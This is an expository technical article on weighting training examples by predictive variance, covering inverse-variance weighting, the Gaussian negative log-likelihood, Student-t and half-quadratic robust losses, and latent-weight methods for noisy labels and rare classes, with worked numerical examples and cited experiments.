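# Reweighting training examples by predictive variance

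## Noisy labels, rare classes and uncertain predictions

Supervised learning fits a model to examples that each pair an input with a label, such as a photograph with the name of the thing it shows or a house with its price. Standard training counts every example equally. It computes a loss for each example, which grows as the model's prediction gets further from the label, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. Weighted training first multiplies each loss by a weight assigned to that example. An example with weight 0.1 contributes a tenth as much to the adjustment as it would with weight 1, and an example with weight zero has no effect.

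Training examples can be weighted by predictive variance, which measures how widely the outcome is expected to vary around the model's prediction for a given input. Examples with high variance get low weights because they are thought to carry less information or to be more likely to have bad labels. Statisticians have long used a version of this rule and can prove that it is optimal in its original setting, but the proof does not carry over to neural network classifiers.

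Suppose a team wants to sort 1,000 street photographs into "car" and "ambulance". Cars appear in 980 of them and ambulances in 20. The labellers get 5% of each class wrong, so 49 cars become "ambulances" and one ambulance becomes a "car". The training set then holds 68 photographs labelled "ambulance", of which 49, or 72%, show cars. Only one of the 932 photographs labelled "car" shows an ambulance.

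Label noise means that some training examples have wrong labels. Class imbalance means that some classes (the head) have many examples and others (the tail) have few. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) introduces imbalance with the example of driving data, where most vehicles are ordinary but a model must still learn to recognise emergency vehicles. The paper also cites earlier work in which a standard image network could fit any proportion of flipped labels, but generalised poorly afterwards. A large network therefore will not reliably average out label errors.

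Label noise comes in several kinds. Under symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. Under pair-flip noise, it is always one particular similar class, as when labellers mistake ambulances for vans. With ten classes and a 45% error rate, the right label appears 55% of the time under either kind. Each wrong label appears 5% of the time under symmetric noise, but under pair-flip noise a single wrong label appears 45% of the time, which makes the right one far harder to identify. Instance-dependent noise affects some inputs, such as blurred photographs, more often than others. Human errors appear to be instance-dependent, at least in CIFAR-10N, a collection of small images that people relabelled by hand. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, note that the original study of the collection reported noise that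 depends on the image's features. The kind of noise matters for reweighting because a weight computed from the photograph alone can pick out likely errors only if some photographs are more likely to be mislabelled than others.

### Inverse-variance weighting

The classical rule is easiest to see when the label is a number rather than a class. Ten people guess the age of someone in a photograph. Each guess is the true age plus an error that averages zero, the errors are independent, and guess i has error variance σᵢ². When the variances differ, the noise is heteroscedastic. Mai, Khamies and Paull (2021) use age-guessing as an example in *Batch Inverse-Variance Weighting*, and explain that the variances would differ because 75 is easier to confuse with 85 than 5 is with 15, and because one labeller may know the person.

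Any weighted mean of the guesses, Σ aᵢyᵢ, with shares aᵢ that sum to one, is right on average and has variance Σ aᵢ²σᵢ². Moving a small amount of share from guess i to guess j changes the variance at the rate 2aⱼσⱼ² − 2aᵢσᵢ². At the minimum, this rate must be zero for every pair, so aᵢσᵢ² is the same for every guess and each share is proportional to 1/σᵢ². Weighting each example by one divided by its noise variance is called inverse-variance weighting, and the resulting mean has variance 1/Σ(1/σᵢ²).

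Suppose nine guesses have variance 1 and a tenth has variance 100. The plain mean has variance (9 + 100)/10² = 1.09, which is worse than using one good guess alone. The mean weighted by inverse variance has variance 1/(9 + 0.01) = 0.111.

Discarding the bad guess would also give 0.111, to three decimal places. When labels are either good or hopeless, weighting does little more than a filter would, so its advantage has to come from the labels in between. Mai and colleagues found this pattern in neural networks. They added noise of known variance to two datasets, one of faces labeled with ages and one of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and trained with a version of the inverse-variance rule that rescales the weights within each batch of examples. Weighting matched a cutoff that discarded the noisy labels when there were two sharply separated noise levels, and it had the lowest error in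 every comparison when the variances were spread along a continuum. In one of the age tests, its error was 0.46, against 0.50 for the best cutoff, 0.56 for unweighted training and 0.25 for training on clean labels. The improvement over the cutoff is about the size of the spread between runs. The improvement over unweighted training is more reliable, and removes about a third of the error that the noise had added.

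Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative as the weighted set. The usual formula, from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, is (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². For the ten guesses it gives 9.01²/9.0001, or about 9. The formula depends only on how concentrated the weights are, not on how good the labels are. Equal weights would give 10 here, even though they produce the mean with variance 1.09.

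Concentration becomes a problem at the other extreme. If one guess has a variance of 0.0001 and the other nine have a variance of 1, the effective sample size falls to 1.002. That is fine for estimating one person's age, because the nearly exact guess is worth more than the rest together. But a network has to learn from many different faces, and with these weights one face dominates its batch. Mai and colleagues therefore add a small constant to every variance before dividing. A constant of 0.05 raises the effective sample size here to 2.0.

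### Where the guarantee stops

The argument extends from a mean to a linear regression, where it is called the Gauss–Markov theorem. *Heteroscedasticity of Denoising Score Matching with Generalised Smooth Noise* (2025) summarises the theorem as saying that inverse-variance weights give the best linear unbiased estimator, meaning the one with the least variance among all estimators that are linear in the labels and right on average. The theorem requires known variances (at least up to a common factor), noise that averages zero and is uncorrelated between examples, and a model of the correct form.

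Label variances are rarely known. Mai and colleagues could not find any regression dataset that recorded the uncertainty of its labels, so they generated the noise themselves. In their tests, random errors in the stated variances did little harm. That is mildly reassuring, but a network that is still learning can misestimate variances systematically, and their tests did not cover that case.

The theorem requires a correct model. If the true relation is a curve and the model is a straight line, no line fits everywhere, so the weights determine where it fits, and a region with noisy labels gets a poor fit even if it contains plenty of data. Mai and colleagues raise a related worry that networks will do worse in noisy regions of the input space, both because the labels are worse and because learning is slower there. The theorem also doesn't cover how training reaches its answer. *Heteroscedasticity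 of Denoising Score Matching with Generalised Smooth Noise* reports that statistically optimal weights can make the gradients more variable.

Flipped class labels violate the zero-mean condition. If "ambulance" is coded as 1 and "car" as 0, and labellers err 10% of the time, their labels average 0.9 for an obvious ambulance and 0.1 for an obvious car. The errors always point towards the other class, so they do not cancel. Even a weighted average of a million labels for obvious ambulances would be very close to 0.9 instead of 1.

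Hanada and Futami give a formula for this bias. Let a be the chance that a labeller answers "ambulance" for a car, and b the chance that they answer "ambulance" for an ambulance. If the true probability of an ambulance is m, the expected share of "ambulance" labels is a + (b − a)m. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, a true probability of 0.6 becomes 0.58, and a classifier that learns from the labels still picks the right class. If the labellers often miss ambulances, so that b is only 0.7, then 0.6 becomes 0.46 and the classifier picks the wrong class. Adding more examples does not remove the bias, and in general neither does averaging several labellers' answers or taking a majority vote.

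Their remedy is to correct the labels first and then weight them. The corrected label, (label − a)/(b − a), has the right average but is noisier. If one labeller errs 10% of the time in both directions and another errs 30% of the time, their raw labels have noise variances of 0.09 and 0.21. After correction the variances are 0.14 and 1.31, and inverse-variance weighting gives the first labeller 90% of the weight. Hanada and Futami used this procedure to adjust the probabilities of already trained classifiers, rather than to train new ones. On an income dataset with simulated labellers, fitting the adjustment to the plain average of the noisy labels raised the calibration error (the typical gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) from 6.6 to 9.2 percentage points. Fitting a simple binned adjustment to the corrected and weighted labels lowered it to 0.8. But the method requires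 error rates that are the same for all inputs of a class. If those rates are unknown, it also requires labels from several people per example, and most training sets have only one.

### The two parts of predictive variance

Without a recorded noise variance, the weight has to come from the model's own uncertainty. Take a binary label y and a model that gives the probability p that y is 1. If p is correct, the variance of y is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and vanishes as p nears 0 or 1. Usually, though, the training data are compatible with many models, and these disagree about p. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, apply the law of total variance to this situation:

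Var(y) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

Both terms on the right are computed over the plausible models. The average of p(1 − p) is the aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data and remains however much data one collects. The variance of p is the epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model and which more data would reduce. With more than two classes, Sale and colleagues do this calculation for each class and add the results. For a numerical label, the same law splits the variance into the average noise variance and the variance of the predicted means, a formula that *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits to Depeweg and colleagues.

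If two models both output 0.5, the average of p(1 − p) over their outputs p is 0.25, and the variance between the outputs is 0. If they output 0.1 and 0.9, the two terms are 0.09 and 0.16. The total is 0.25 both times because the terms always add up to p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average prediction, here 0.5. The first case might be a vehicle too blurred to identify, and the second a sharp picture of an ambulance in an unfamiliar livery. A weight based on total variance treats the two cases the same, even though more photographs of ambulances would resolve only the second.

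Many papers measure the same two parts with entropy instead of variance, which can give different results. If two models output 0.4 and 0.6, and two others output 0.1 and 0.3, each pair differs by 0.2 and Var(p) is 0.01 in both cases. But the entropy-based epistemic part is 0.029 bits for the first pair and 0.047 bits for the second. Sale and colleagues consider this difference a defect of entropy and prove that their variance version avoids it.

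There are five common ways to obtain the variances:

- A variance output: the network predicts a noise variance next to its main prediction, and learns it through the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, a regression loss that divides each squared error by the predicted variance.
- Dropout: the user switches off random parts of the network, repeats the prediction many times and measures the spread.
- An ensemble: several networks learn the same task separately, and their disagreement estimates Var(p).
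- A parameter posterior: training produces a probability distribution over the parameters, and predictions vary with the draw.
- Recorded predictions: the user logs the network's prediction for each example as training proceeds and takes the variance over time.

A variance output estimates only aleatoric uncertainty, while the spread of an ensemble's probabilities estimates only epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, combined a variance output with dropout to estimate both with one network. The choice of method often depends on what each one requires. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, point out that ensembles require training several models, dropout requires a network built for it, and the Laplace approximation,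 a standard parameter posterior, requires curvature calculations on the training data.

In practice the two parts are much harder to separate than the formula suggests. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) reviews an experiment with an ensemble trained on ImageNet, a large image collection, in which the two estimates were almost perfectly correlated. The supposedly epistemic estimate predicted disagreement among human annotators just as well as the aleatoric one. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) report the same entanglement in the entropy version. They also find that the epistemic part shrinks as models grow, which they attribute partly to the arithmetic of small ensembles. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) say in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty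 Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* that there is no agreed definition to test against, so they built 13 partly synthetic datasets with known answers.

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can mislead. If five untrained networks all output 0.5 for every photograph, the aleatoric part of the variance is 0.25 and the epistemic part is zero, so the uncertainty looks like noise in the data even though the networks have learned nothing. A method meant to give less weight only to noisy examples may therefore also give less weight to examples the model has not yet learned.

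### What a weight depends on

Predictive variance does not depend on the label that an example carries. Loss does, because it measures the disagreement between the prediction and that label. Here are four photographs with one model's predictions, using p(1 − p) for the variance and the usual logarithmic loss:

| Photograph | Given label | Predicted probability of "ambulance" | Variance | Inverse-variance weight | Loss |
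|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear car | car | 0.05 | 0.048 | 21 | 0.05 |
| Clear car | ambulance (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.048 | 21 | 3.00 |
| Blurred vehicle | car | 0.50 | 0.250 | 4 | 0.69 |
| Unusual ambulance | ambulance | 0.30 | 0.210 | 4.8 | 1.20 |

The mislabelled car shares the highest weight in the table because the model's prediction for it is confident and the variance is calculated without using the label. Variance weighting can therefore reduce the harm from wrong labels only to the extent that they are concentrated on inputs where the model is unsure. That is plausible for errors caused by blurred photographs, but not for misclicks. A loss-based weight would be low for the mislabelled car, but also for the unusual ambulance, whose label is correct. *Heteroskedastic and Imbalanced Deep Learning with Adaptive Regularization* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes mislabelled, ambiguous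 and rare examples as hard to tell apart. Under either kind of weight, reducing the influence of noisy examples tends to reduce the influence of rare ones too.

If a model has unlimited data and can set its prediction for each input independently, weighting changes its final predictions only if the weights depend on the label. Suppose 70% of the labels that labellers would give a photograph are "ambulance". With a positive weight w that depends only on the input, the model chooses its predicted probability f to minimise w × [−0.7 ln f − 0.3 ln(1 − f)]. The minimum is at f = 0.7 for any w, because w multiplies the whole expression. Such a weight can still help when data are limited, by reducing the influence of noise on the fit, and when the model is less flexible, by changing how it compromises between inputs.

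If the weight depends on the label instead, and "car" labels get a quarter of the weight of "ambulance" labels, the minimum moves to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.075), or about 0.90. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes deliberate uses of both input-dependent and label-dependent weights. If the mix of inputs will change after training, input-dependent weights correct for it, and the probability of each label given the input stays the same. If the mix of classes will change, the weights have to depend on the label. Weighting the 20 ambulances by 49 to balance the 980 cars raises an ideal prediction of 0.10 to 0.84.

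With noisy labels, this power can help or harm. The 70% might come from a clearly visible ambulance whose labels were flipped 30% of the time. The correct probability is then 1, so moving from 0.7 to 0.90 is an improvement. But if the vehicle is so blurred that 0.7 is the correct probability, the same move makes the model overconfident. The label frequencies are identical in both cases, so telling them apart takes outside information, such as a few labels known to be clean or an assumption about how the errors arose.

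## Predicting a noise variance for each example in regression

For each input, a network with a variance output predicts a mean, such as the age of the person in a photograph, and a variance v of the label around that mean. The training set contains no correct values of v, so the network has to learn v from the errors of its mean predictions.

### The Gaussian negative log-likelihood

Suppose labels scatter around the predicted mean μ in a bell curve with variance v. A label y that misses the mean by r = y − μ then has probability density exp(−r²/2v)/√(2πv). Taking the negative logarithm and dropping the constant gives the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL):

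L = ½ log v + r²/(2v)

If v is fixed and equal for all examples, minimising L is the same as minimising squared error. If the network predicts v as well, training follows two derivatives:

∂L/∂μ = −r/v

∂L/∂v = (v − r²)/(2v²)

The plain loss r²/2 has first derivative −r with respect to the predicted mean. The NLL divides this derivative by the predicted variance v, which is inverse-variance weighting with a predicted variance in place of a known one. If two age estimates are both 4 years too low and have predicted variances of 1 and 16, their derivatives have magnitudes 4 and 0.25. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) describes the same effect as a change in sampling, because the mean gets the same updates, up to a constant factor, as in squared-error training that draws each example with probability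 proportional to 1/v.

The derivative of the loss with respect to v shows that training raises v when the squared error exceeds it and lowers v when the squared error is smaller. If the network cannot tell a group of inputs apart, it gives them all the same v, and the increases and decreases balance when v equals the group's average squared error.

The term ½ log v penalizes a network for shrinking r²/(2v) by predicting an enormous variance everywhere. For an error of 2, the loss is 2.00 at v = 1, falls to 1.19 at v = 4, and climbs back to 2.32 at v = 100. For an error of 0.1, the loss is −1.80 at v = 0.01 and 2.30 at v = 100. A high variance therefore lowers the loss only where errors are large. Predicting too low a variance raises the loss more than predicting too high a one. Ten times the right variance raises the loss 0.70 above its minimum, while a tenth of it raises the loss by 3.35.

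### From error bars to loss attenuation

The method dates from 1994, when Nix and Weigend's *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* added a variance output to a small network. This output had its own hidden layer and an exponential function to keep it positive. Nix and Weigend mainly wanted error bars, but they noticed that dividing each squared error by the predicted variance v also produced "weighted regression". Training gave more weight to examples that the network could predict well, and outliers from noisy regions did less harm to the fit elsewhere.

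Training had three phases. The network first learned the mean from half the data with ordinary squared error. It was then frozen while the variance output learned from the squared errors on the other half, because errors on examples the network has already fitted underestimate the noise. In the third phase, everything trained together with the full loss on a new random half. Starting with the full loss often gave poor solutions, because early errors are large when the network has learned little, and the variance output then assigns those examples a high noise variance.

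The first test used 1,000 points from a wavy curve whose noise variance ranged from 0.02 to 1.02. On 100,000 fresh points, the squared error, as a share of the labels' total variance, was 0.593 after the first phase and 0.570 after the last. Even the true curve would have scored 0.563 because the test labels were noisy, so the later phases removed about three quarters of the avoidable error. Most of the improvement was in the low-noise region, and accuracy fell slightly where noise was high. Some of the improvement may have come from the new half of the data, which included points that the mean had not been trained on.

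Kendall and Gal applied the method to deep vision networks in 2017 and called its effect learned loss attenuation. Their networks predict s = log v and multiply the squared error by exp(−s), which avoids dividing by zero. They argued that a network could learn to reduce the effect of erroneous labels, and stressed that the weighting follows from the probability model and is not ad hoc.

Their depth experiments used a Laplace distribution instead of a Gaussian, which gives the loss |r|/b + log b with a predicted scale b. The weight is 1/b, and an example's pull on the mean no longer grows with its error, so this loss is less sensitive to outliers even when b is constant. For segmentation, where the network assigns a class to every pixel, they applied the predicted noise to the classifier's raw scores. The segmentation scores below are the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage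 of their union.

| Task and measure | Baseline | With predicted noise | With predicted noise and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make3D depth, relative error (lower is better) | 0.167 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Make3D depth, root-mean-square error (lower is better) | 3.92 | 3.93 | 4.08 |
| CamVid street scenes, overlap (higher is better) | 67.1 | 67.4 | 67.5 |
| NYUv2 indoor scenes, overlap (higher is better) | 36.5 | 37.1 | 37.3 |

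In the depth experiments, relative error fell by 11%, but root-mean-square error did not improve. A likely reason is that distant pixels produce the largest absolute errors. Kendall and Gal observed higher predicted noise at large depths, so the weighting would have shifted the fit towards nearby pixels, where the same error is a larger fraction of the depth. The segmentation gains are small. On CamVid, predicted noise added 0.3 points, while Kendall and Gal's reimplementation of the baseline had already beaten the published version by 0.2. They did not add wrong labels to any of these datasets, so the experiments are weak evidence about label noise.

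Much larger models still use learned attenuation. *VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a network that reconstructs 3D scenes from photographs, and *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps it in a successor with up to 10 billion parameters. For each pixel the network outputs a weight c, and the core of the loss is c|r| − α log c, where α is a constant. With α = 1, this is the Laplace loss with c in place of 1/b. For a given error r, the weight that minimizes this expression is α/|r|. *EndoVGGT* (2026), a version for surgical images, uses the squared error and derives a best weight proportional to 1/r².

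The full VGGT loss also applies c to errors in how depth changes between neighbouring pixels. In *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT*, Hillemann, Langendörfer and colleagues (2026) describe the loss as a heuristic not strictly derived from a likelihood. They tested the learned confidences on 15 benchmark scenes. Discarding the least confident points clearly improved the 3D points that the network predicts directly, but barely changed reconstructions from the depth maps. They attribute this second result to poor confidence predictions. Data cleaning was still necessary with learned weights. Before training VGGT-Ω, Wang and colleagues filtered about 40 million videos down to 0.8 million with accurate annotations.

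### When each label's variance is known

The batch rule of Mai and colleagues takes a known noise variance σₖ² for each label. With Lₖ as the squared error of example k, the loss for a batch is

L = [Σ Lₖ/(σₖ² + ε)] / [Σ 1/(σₖ² + ε)]

The denominator limits the size of the update. In a batch of 256 labels with variance 1, plain inverse-variance weights sum to 256. If one of those labels has variance 0.0001 instead, they sum to 10,255, so the batch counts about 40 times as much as a batch without such a label. Dividing by the sum removes that difference, but the precise label still has 98% of the weight within its batch. The constant ε evens out the weights, as it did for the ten guesses. Setting ε to 0.05 reduces the precise label's share to 8%. Mai and colleagues found that values from 0.01 to 0.1 worked when the labels were scaled to have variance 1.

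The "Uneven noise" column below is the age test already described. For the other two columns, Mai and colleagues kept the average variance the same but made more labels almost exact and others much worse. The figures are the lowest test errors:

| Training method | Uneven noise | More uneven | Most uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Best cutoff | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
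| Plain inverse variance | 0.99 | 1.65 | diverged |
| Batch inverse variance | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Clean labels, equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With equal weights, performance depended only on the average noise. The batch method improved as the noise became more uneven, because it could rely on the growing number of low-noise labels. Plain inverse-variance weighting, which is optimal for a linear model, did worse than no weighting at all, and in the last column training diverged on every run. Adding ε fixed most of this. Normalisation added little beyond that, because the experiments used the Adam optimiser, which already cancels any constant factor in the loss. Mai and colleagues expect normalisation to matter more with plain gradient descent.

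A variance output could not have reproduced these gains, because Mai and colleagues drew each label's noise variance at random, independently of the photograph. Two nearly identical faces could have labels with variances of 0.1 and 10, and a network could not tell from the pictures which was which. Its best prediction would be the same average variance for every face, which means equal weights and an error of about 0.56. Reducing the error to 0.33 depends on knowing something about how each label was made.

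Unlike known variances, predicted variances also change during training as the network's errors change, so an example can lose weight merely because the network has not fitted it yet. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, found that networks trained to predict both a mean and a variance can predict the mean significantly less accurately than the same networks trained on squared error alone.

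### What a variance output can learn

The predicted variance v tends towards the average squared error among inputs that the network treats alike, so it combines every source of that error. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) considers the case where the true outcome varies with variance u² and labelling adds independent noise with variance σ², so that v tends towards u² + σ². Separating the two requires extra assumptions. The paper assumes that some inputs have almost no natural variation and that labelling noise is the same for all inputs, then estimates σ² from the lowest 1% of predicted variances.

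The predicted variance v also includes the model's own errors. Nix and Weigend's second test predicted a laser's intensity from its past values, and the only noise in the labels came from rounding. The variance output still predicted large errors in some places, because the predicted mean was inaccurate there. Squared error on new points still fell from 0.0156 to 0.0139, so weighting by model error isn't always harmful.

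Unfamiliar inputs do not necessarily receive a high v. When Kendall and Gal trained on a quarter of the Make3D images instead of all of them, the average noise variance on test images barely changed (from 0.49 to 0.51), while the variance from dropout rose from 2.8 to 7.7. The network trained on all the images predicted a noise variance of 0.46 on indoor scenes, which were unlike anything in the training set. A rare training example can get a low weight only if the network makes large errors on it or on inputs that look similar.

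Predicting a noise variance for each example works well when label noise depends on something visible in the input, such as blur in a photograph. Suppose labellers guess ages with a variance of 1 from clear photographs and 100 from blurred ones. A network that learns to recognise blur gives each blurred photograph a hundredth of the weight of a clear one. This does not help if the labellers consistently guess 5 years too high, because the predicted mean rises with the labels and the scatter around it stays the same.

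A single wrong label among similar correct ones is a harder case. Suppose there are 100 clear photographs of people who look about 40. Ninety-nine labels have errors with variance 1, and a typing mistake makes the last one 30 years too high. The average squared error is about (99 + 900)/100, or 10. If the network predicts the same age and variance for all the photographs, each gets v = 10 and a weight of 0.1, including the mislabelled one. Because the weights are equal, the mistake still raises the age estimate by 0.3 years, as it would under squared error. It also cuts the whole group's influence on the rest of the model to a tenth, including that of the 99 good labels.

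The network can identify the bad label only by memorising that photograph. It could then predict v = 900 for it and v = 1 for the others. The bad label's error of 30 would pull on the predicted mean with a strength of 30/900, or about 0.03, compared with about 1 for an ordinary label. If v matched every example's squared error, the loss would become log |r| plus a constant, where r is the error, and this is a robust loss. But a network that can memorise the photograph can also memorise its label. If it does, the error shrinks to zero, v shrinks with it, and the wrong label gets a very large weight.

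Holding out data for the variance, as Nix and Weigend did in their second phase, avoids this. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) use held-out examples to fit a variance model to the internal layers of an already trained network. The resulting uncertainty estimates are competitive with those of networks that learn the mean and variance together. But because the mean has already been trained, using these variances as example weights would require training the network again.

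## Robust losses and latent weights

Training could store a separate variance v for each example in the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, rather than have the network predict it, and set v to the value that minimises that example's loss. The minimum is at v = r², where r is the error, and the loss there is log |r| plus a constant.

The slope of this loss is 1/r, so an error of 10 pulls on the prediction with a strength of 0.1, compared with 10 under the squared-error loss r²/2. But an error of 0.01 pulls with a strength of 100, and the loss falls to minus infinity as the error approaches zero. Suppose five people guess someone's age as 38, 40, 41, 43 and 70. The total loss is minus infinity at each guess, so an estimate of 70 scores as well as an estimate of 41.

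### The Student-t loss

The trouble comes from letting v shrink to zero, and a prior distribution on v can prevent that. The usual choice is the inverse-gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to v^(−ν/2 − 1) exp(−νs²/(2v)). Here s is the typical size of an error, and ν controls how tightly the prior holds v near s². Averaging the Gaussian density of the error over this prior, instead of picking the single best v, gives a density proportional to

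(νs² + r²)^(−(ν + 1)/2)

This is the Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, which resembles a bell curve but makes large errors much less surprising. Its negative logarithm is the Student-t loss, and the slope of that loss is

(r/s²) × (ν + 1)/(ν + r²/s²)

The first factor is the slope of the squared-error loss with a noise variance of s², so the second factor is the example's weight. With ν = 4 and s = 1, an error of 1 has weight 1 and an error of 10 has weight 0.048. The pull on the prediction, which is the weight times the error, peaks at 1.25 for an error of 2. It falls to 0.48 for an error of 10 and 0.17 for an error of 30.

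In the earlier example of 100 clear photographs, one label that was 30 years too high moved the age estimate by 0.3 years. The Student-t loss with the same ν and s reduces this shift to about 0.002 years, and the 99 good labels keep ordinary weights. The weight depends on a photograph's label as well as its content, so the network doesn't need to recognise the mislabelled photograph.

This is still inverse-variance weighting, but with an uncertain variance. The expected value of 1/v given the error r is (ν + 1)/(νs² + r²), which is the weight above divided by s². The loss approaches squared error as ν becomes very large. As ν approaches zero, the weight approaches s²/r², which has the same shape as with free variances.

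The case ν = 1 is the Cauchy loss. Yang and Feng (2020), in *Half-Quadratic Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Robust Orthogonal Tensor Approximation*, give a short proof that this loss is also a minimum over weights:

½δ² log(1 + r²/δ²) = min over w of [½wr² + ½δ²(w − log w − 1)]

The constant δ is the scale, and the best weight is w = δ²/(δ² + r²). Substituting w = δ²/v turns the bracket into δ² times the sum of the Gaussian negative log-likelihood and δ²/(2v), up to a constant. The extra term penalises small variances, which raises the best v from r² to r² + δ². Because this is always at least δ², the pull at zero error is no longer infinite.

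### The duality and its algorithm

The same construction works for a whole class of losses. Take an ordinary loss f and pass it through a curve σ(f) that starts with slope 1 and flattens out as f grows. Such a curve lies below all of its tangent lines and touches each of them at one point. Its height at any f is therefore the lowest height among the tangents there. A tangent with slope u has height uf + Φ(u), where Φ(u) is its height at f = 0, so

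σ(f) = min over u of [uf + Φ(u)]

On the right, u is an example weight and Φ(u) is a penalty for lowering it. The best weight is σ′(f), the slope of σ at f. Minimising a robust loss over the model is the same as minimising a weighted ordinary loss plus this penalty over both the model and the weights. Computer vision researchers call this the Black–Rangarajan duality, after a 1996 paper. Others call it half-quadratic, because in the original version the expression is quadratic in the error once the weights are fixed.

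The original version always produces weighted squares. For a classifier that would mean squaring the cross-entropy (the logarithmic loss −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the given label), which has no obvious purpose. Talak, Georgiou and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models*, removed the square, so that f can be any training loss. Their algorithm alternates between weights and model:

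1. Compute the current loss of every example.
2. Give each example the weight σ′(f).
3. Hold the weights fixed and take one or more gradient steps on the weighted loss.
4. Every few rounds, adjust the scale of σ so that the average weight equals ζ, the fraction of examples that the user expects to be good.

If σ is a straight line up to a cutoff and flat beyond it, examples with losses below the cutoff get weight 1 and those above it get weight 0, so the algorithm trains only on the fraction ζ of examples with the lowest losses. Smoother curves give intermediate weights.

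Talak and colleagues tested the algorithm on three problems. The first was a linear regression with 1,000 points, where up to 90% of the labels had large added errors that averaged zero. Ordinary training on one point at a time did not converge, but their weighted versions did much better. Gradient descent on the full dataset also reached the right solution, so the weights helped by making individual steps less erratic, not by correcting a bias. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the weighted versions beat ordinary training when a large share of the labels was random. The other baselines only clipped or rescaled gradients, so the comparison doesn't show how the algorithm ranks among methods designed for noisy labels.

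The third problem was reconstructing 3D scenes from photographs, with noise added to the camera rays of randomly chosen pixels. With 80% of the pixels corrupted, standard training failed to recover a reasonable image, while training with a cutoff produced a good one.

Talak and colleagues also prove that the weights enlarge the region from which training converges to the solution for clean data. The proof assumes that no example's clean gradient points against the average clean gradient. Examples of a rare class could easily violate this assumption, since improving the fit to them may worsen the fit to the common classes.

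Step 2 has its own weakness, because it uses a poor starting model to choose which examples to trust. Pritts and Köser (2026), in *Robust Local Optimization Done Right*, studied this in camera geometry, where a program estimates how a camera moved by matching points between two photographs. Methods that set weights from the current errors stayed close to their starting estimate, since correct matches with large initial errors had little influence. The most consistent method started all the weights near 1 and optimised them jointly with the model, so the weights could lag behind the errors. The camera models have few parameters, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to neural networks, although those also start with large errors.

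### Weights as hidden variables

The charge Φ(u) acts like a prior on the weights, which suggests treating each weight as an unknown quantity to infer from the data. Wang, Kucukelbir and Blei (2017) did this by raising the likelihood of each observation to the power of its own weight. The logarithm of their model is, up to a constant,

log p(β) + log p(w) + Σ wₙ log ℓ(yₙ | β)

where β stands for the model's parameters and ℓ(yₙ | β) is the likelihood of observation n. Lowering wₙ from 1 reduces the cost of an unlikely observation, but the prior p(w) charges for it.

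They studied three priors. Independent Beta priors keep every weight between 0 and 1. A scaled Dirichlet prior makes the weights sum to the number of observations, so lowering some raises others. Independent Gamma priors allow arbitrarily large weights, and Wang, Kucukelbir and Blei advise against them in practice, but they give a simple formula for the most probable weight:

w = (a − 1)/(b − log ℓ)

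The constants a and b are the parameters of the Gamma prior. With a Gaussian likelihood, −log ℓ is r²/2 plus a constant, so the weight has the Student-t form. Setting a = 3.5 and b = 1.08 reproduces the Student-t weights for ν = 4 and s = 1.

In one simulation, a router's waiting times followed a Poisson distribution with rate 5, except during network failures, when the rate was 50. With failures 25% of the time, the unweighted model estimated a rate of about 18, with little uncertainty. The reweighted models' estimates were much closer to 5. Wang, Kucukelbir and Blei also applied the method to film ratings, where it improved predictions and identified atypical film enthusiasts. These viewers are unusual, but there is no reason to think their ratings are wrong.

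Inferring a full distribution over weights and parameters is expensive for a large network. Karakulev, Zachariah and Singh (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Learning using Latent Bernoulli Variables*, simplified the problem by making each hidden variable a yes-or-no answer to whether the example is good. They keep a single setting of the network's parameters and infer only the probability πᵢ that example i is good. The prior probability of a bad example is ε, the same for all examples. Their method, RLVI, alternates three updates:

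- πᵢ = 1/(1 + (ε/(1 − ε)) exp(ℓᵢ)), where ℓᵢ is now the example's loss
- ε = 1 − the average of the πᵢ
- a gradient step on Σ πᵢℓᵢ

With cross-entropy, exp(ℓ) is 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives to the label, and the first update simplifies to π = p/(p + a) with a = ε/(1 − ε). If ε is 0.2, then a is 0.25, so a label with p = 0.95 has weight 0.79 and one with p = 0.05 has weight 0.17.

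For classification, the formulas don't fully support the automatic estimate of ε, which Karakulev and colleagues present as the main advantage over methods that need the noise rate in advance. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the first update never gives an example a weight above the previous average. For four examples with p = 0.95, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.3 and an average weight of 0.8, the average falls to 0.54 after one pass and 0.31 after two, and further passes would drive it to zero. A usable estimate therefore requires stopping early or rescaling the weights. The relative weights remain informative and approach the ratios of the probabilities p.

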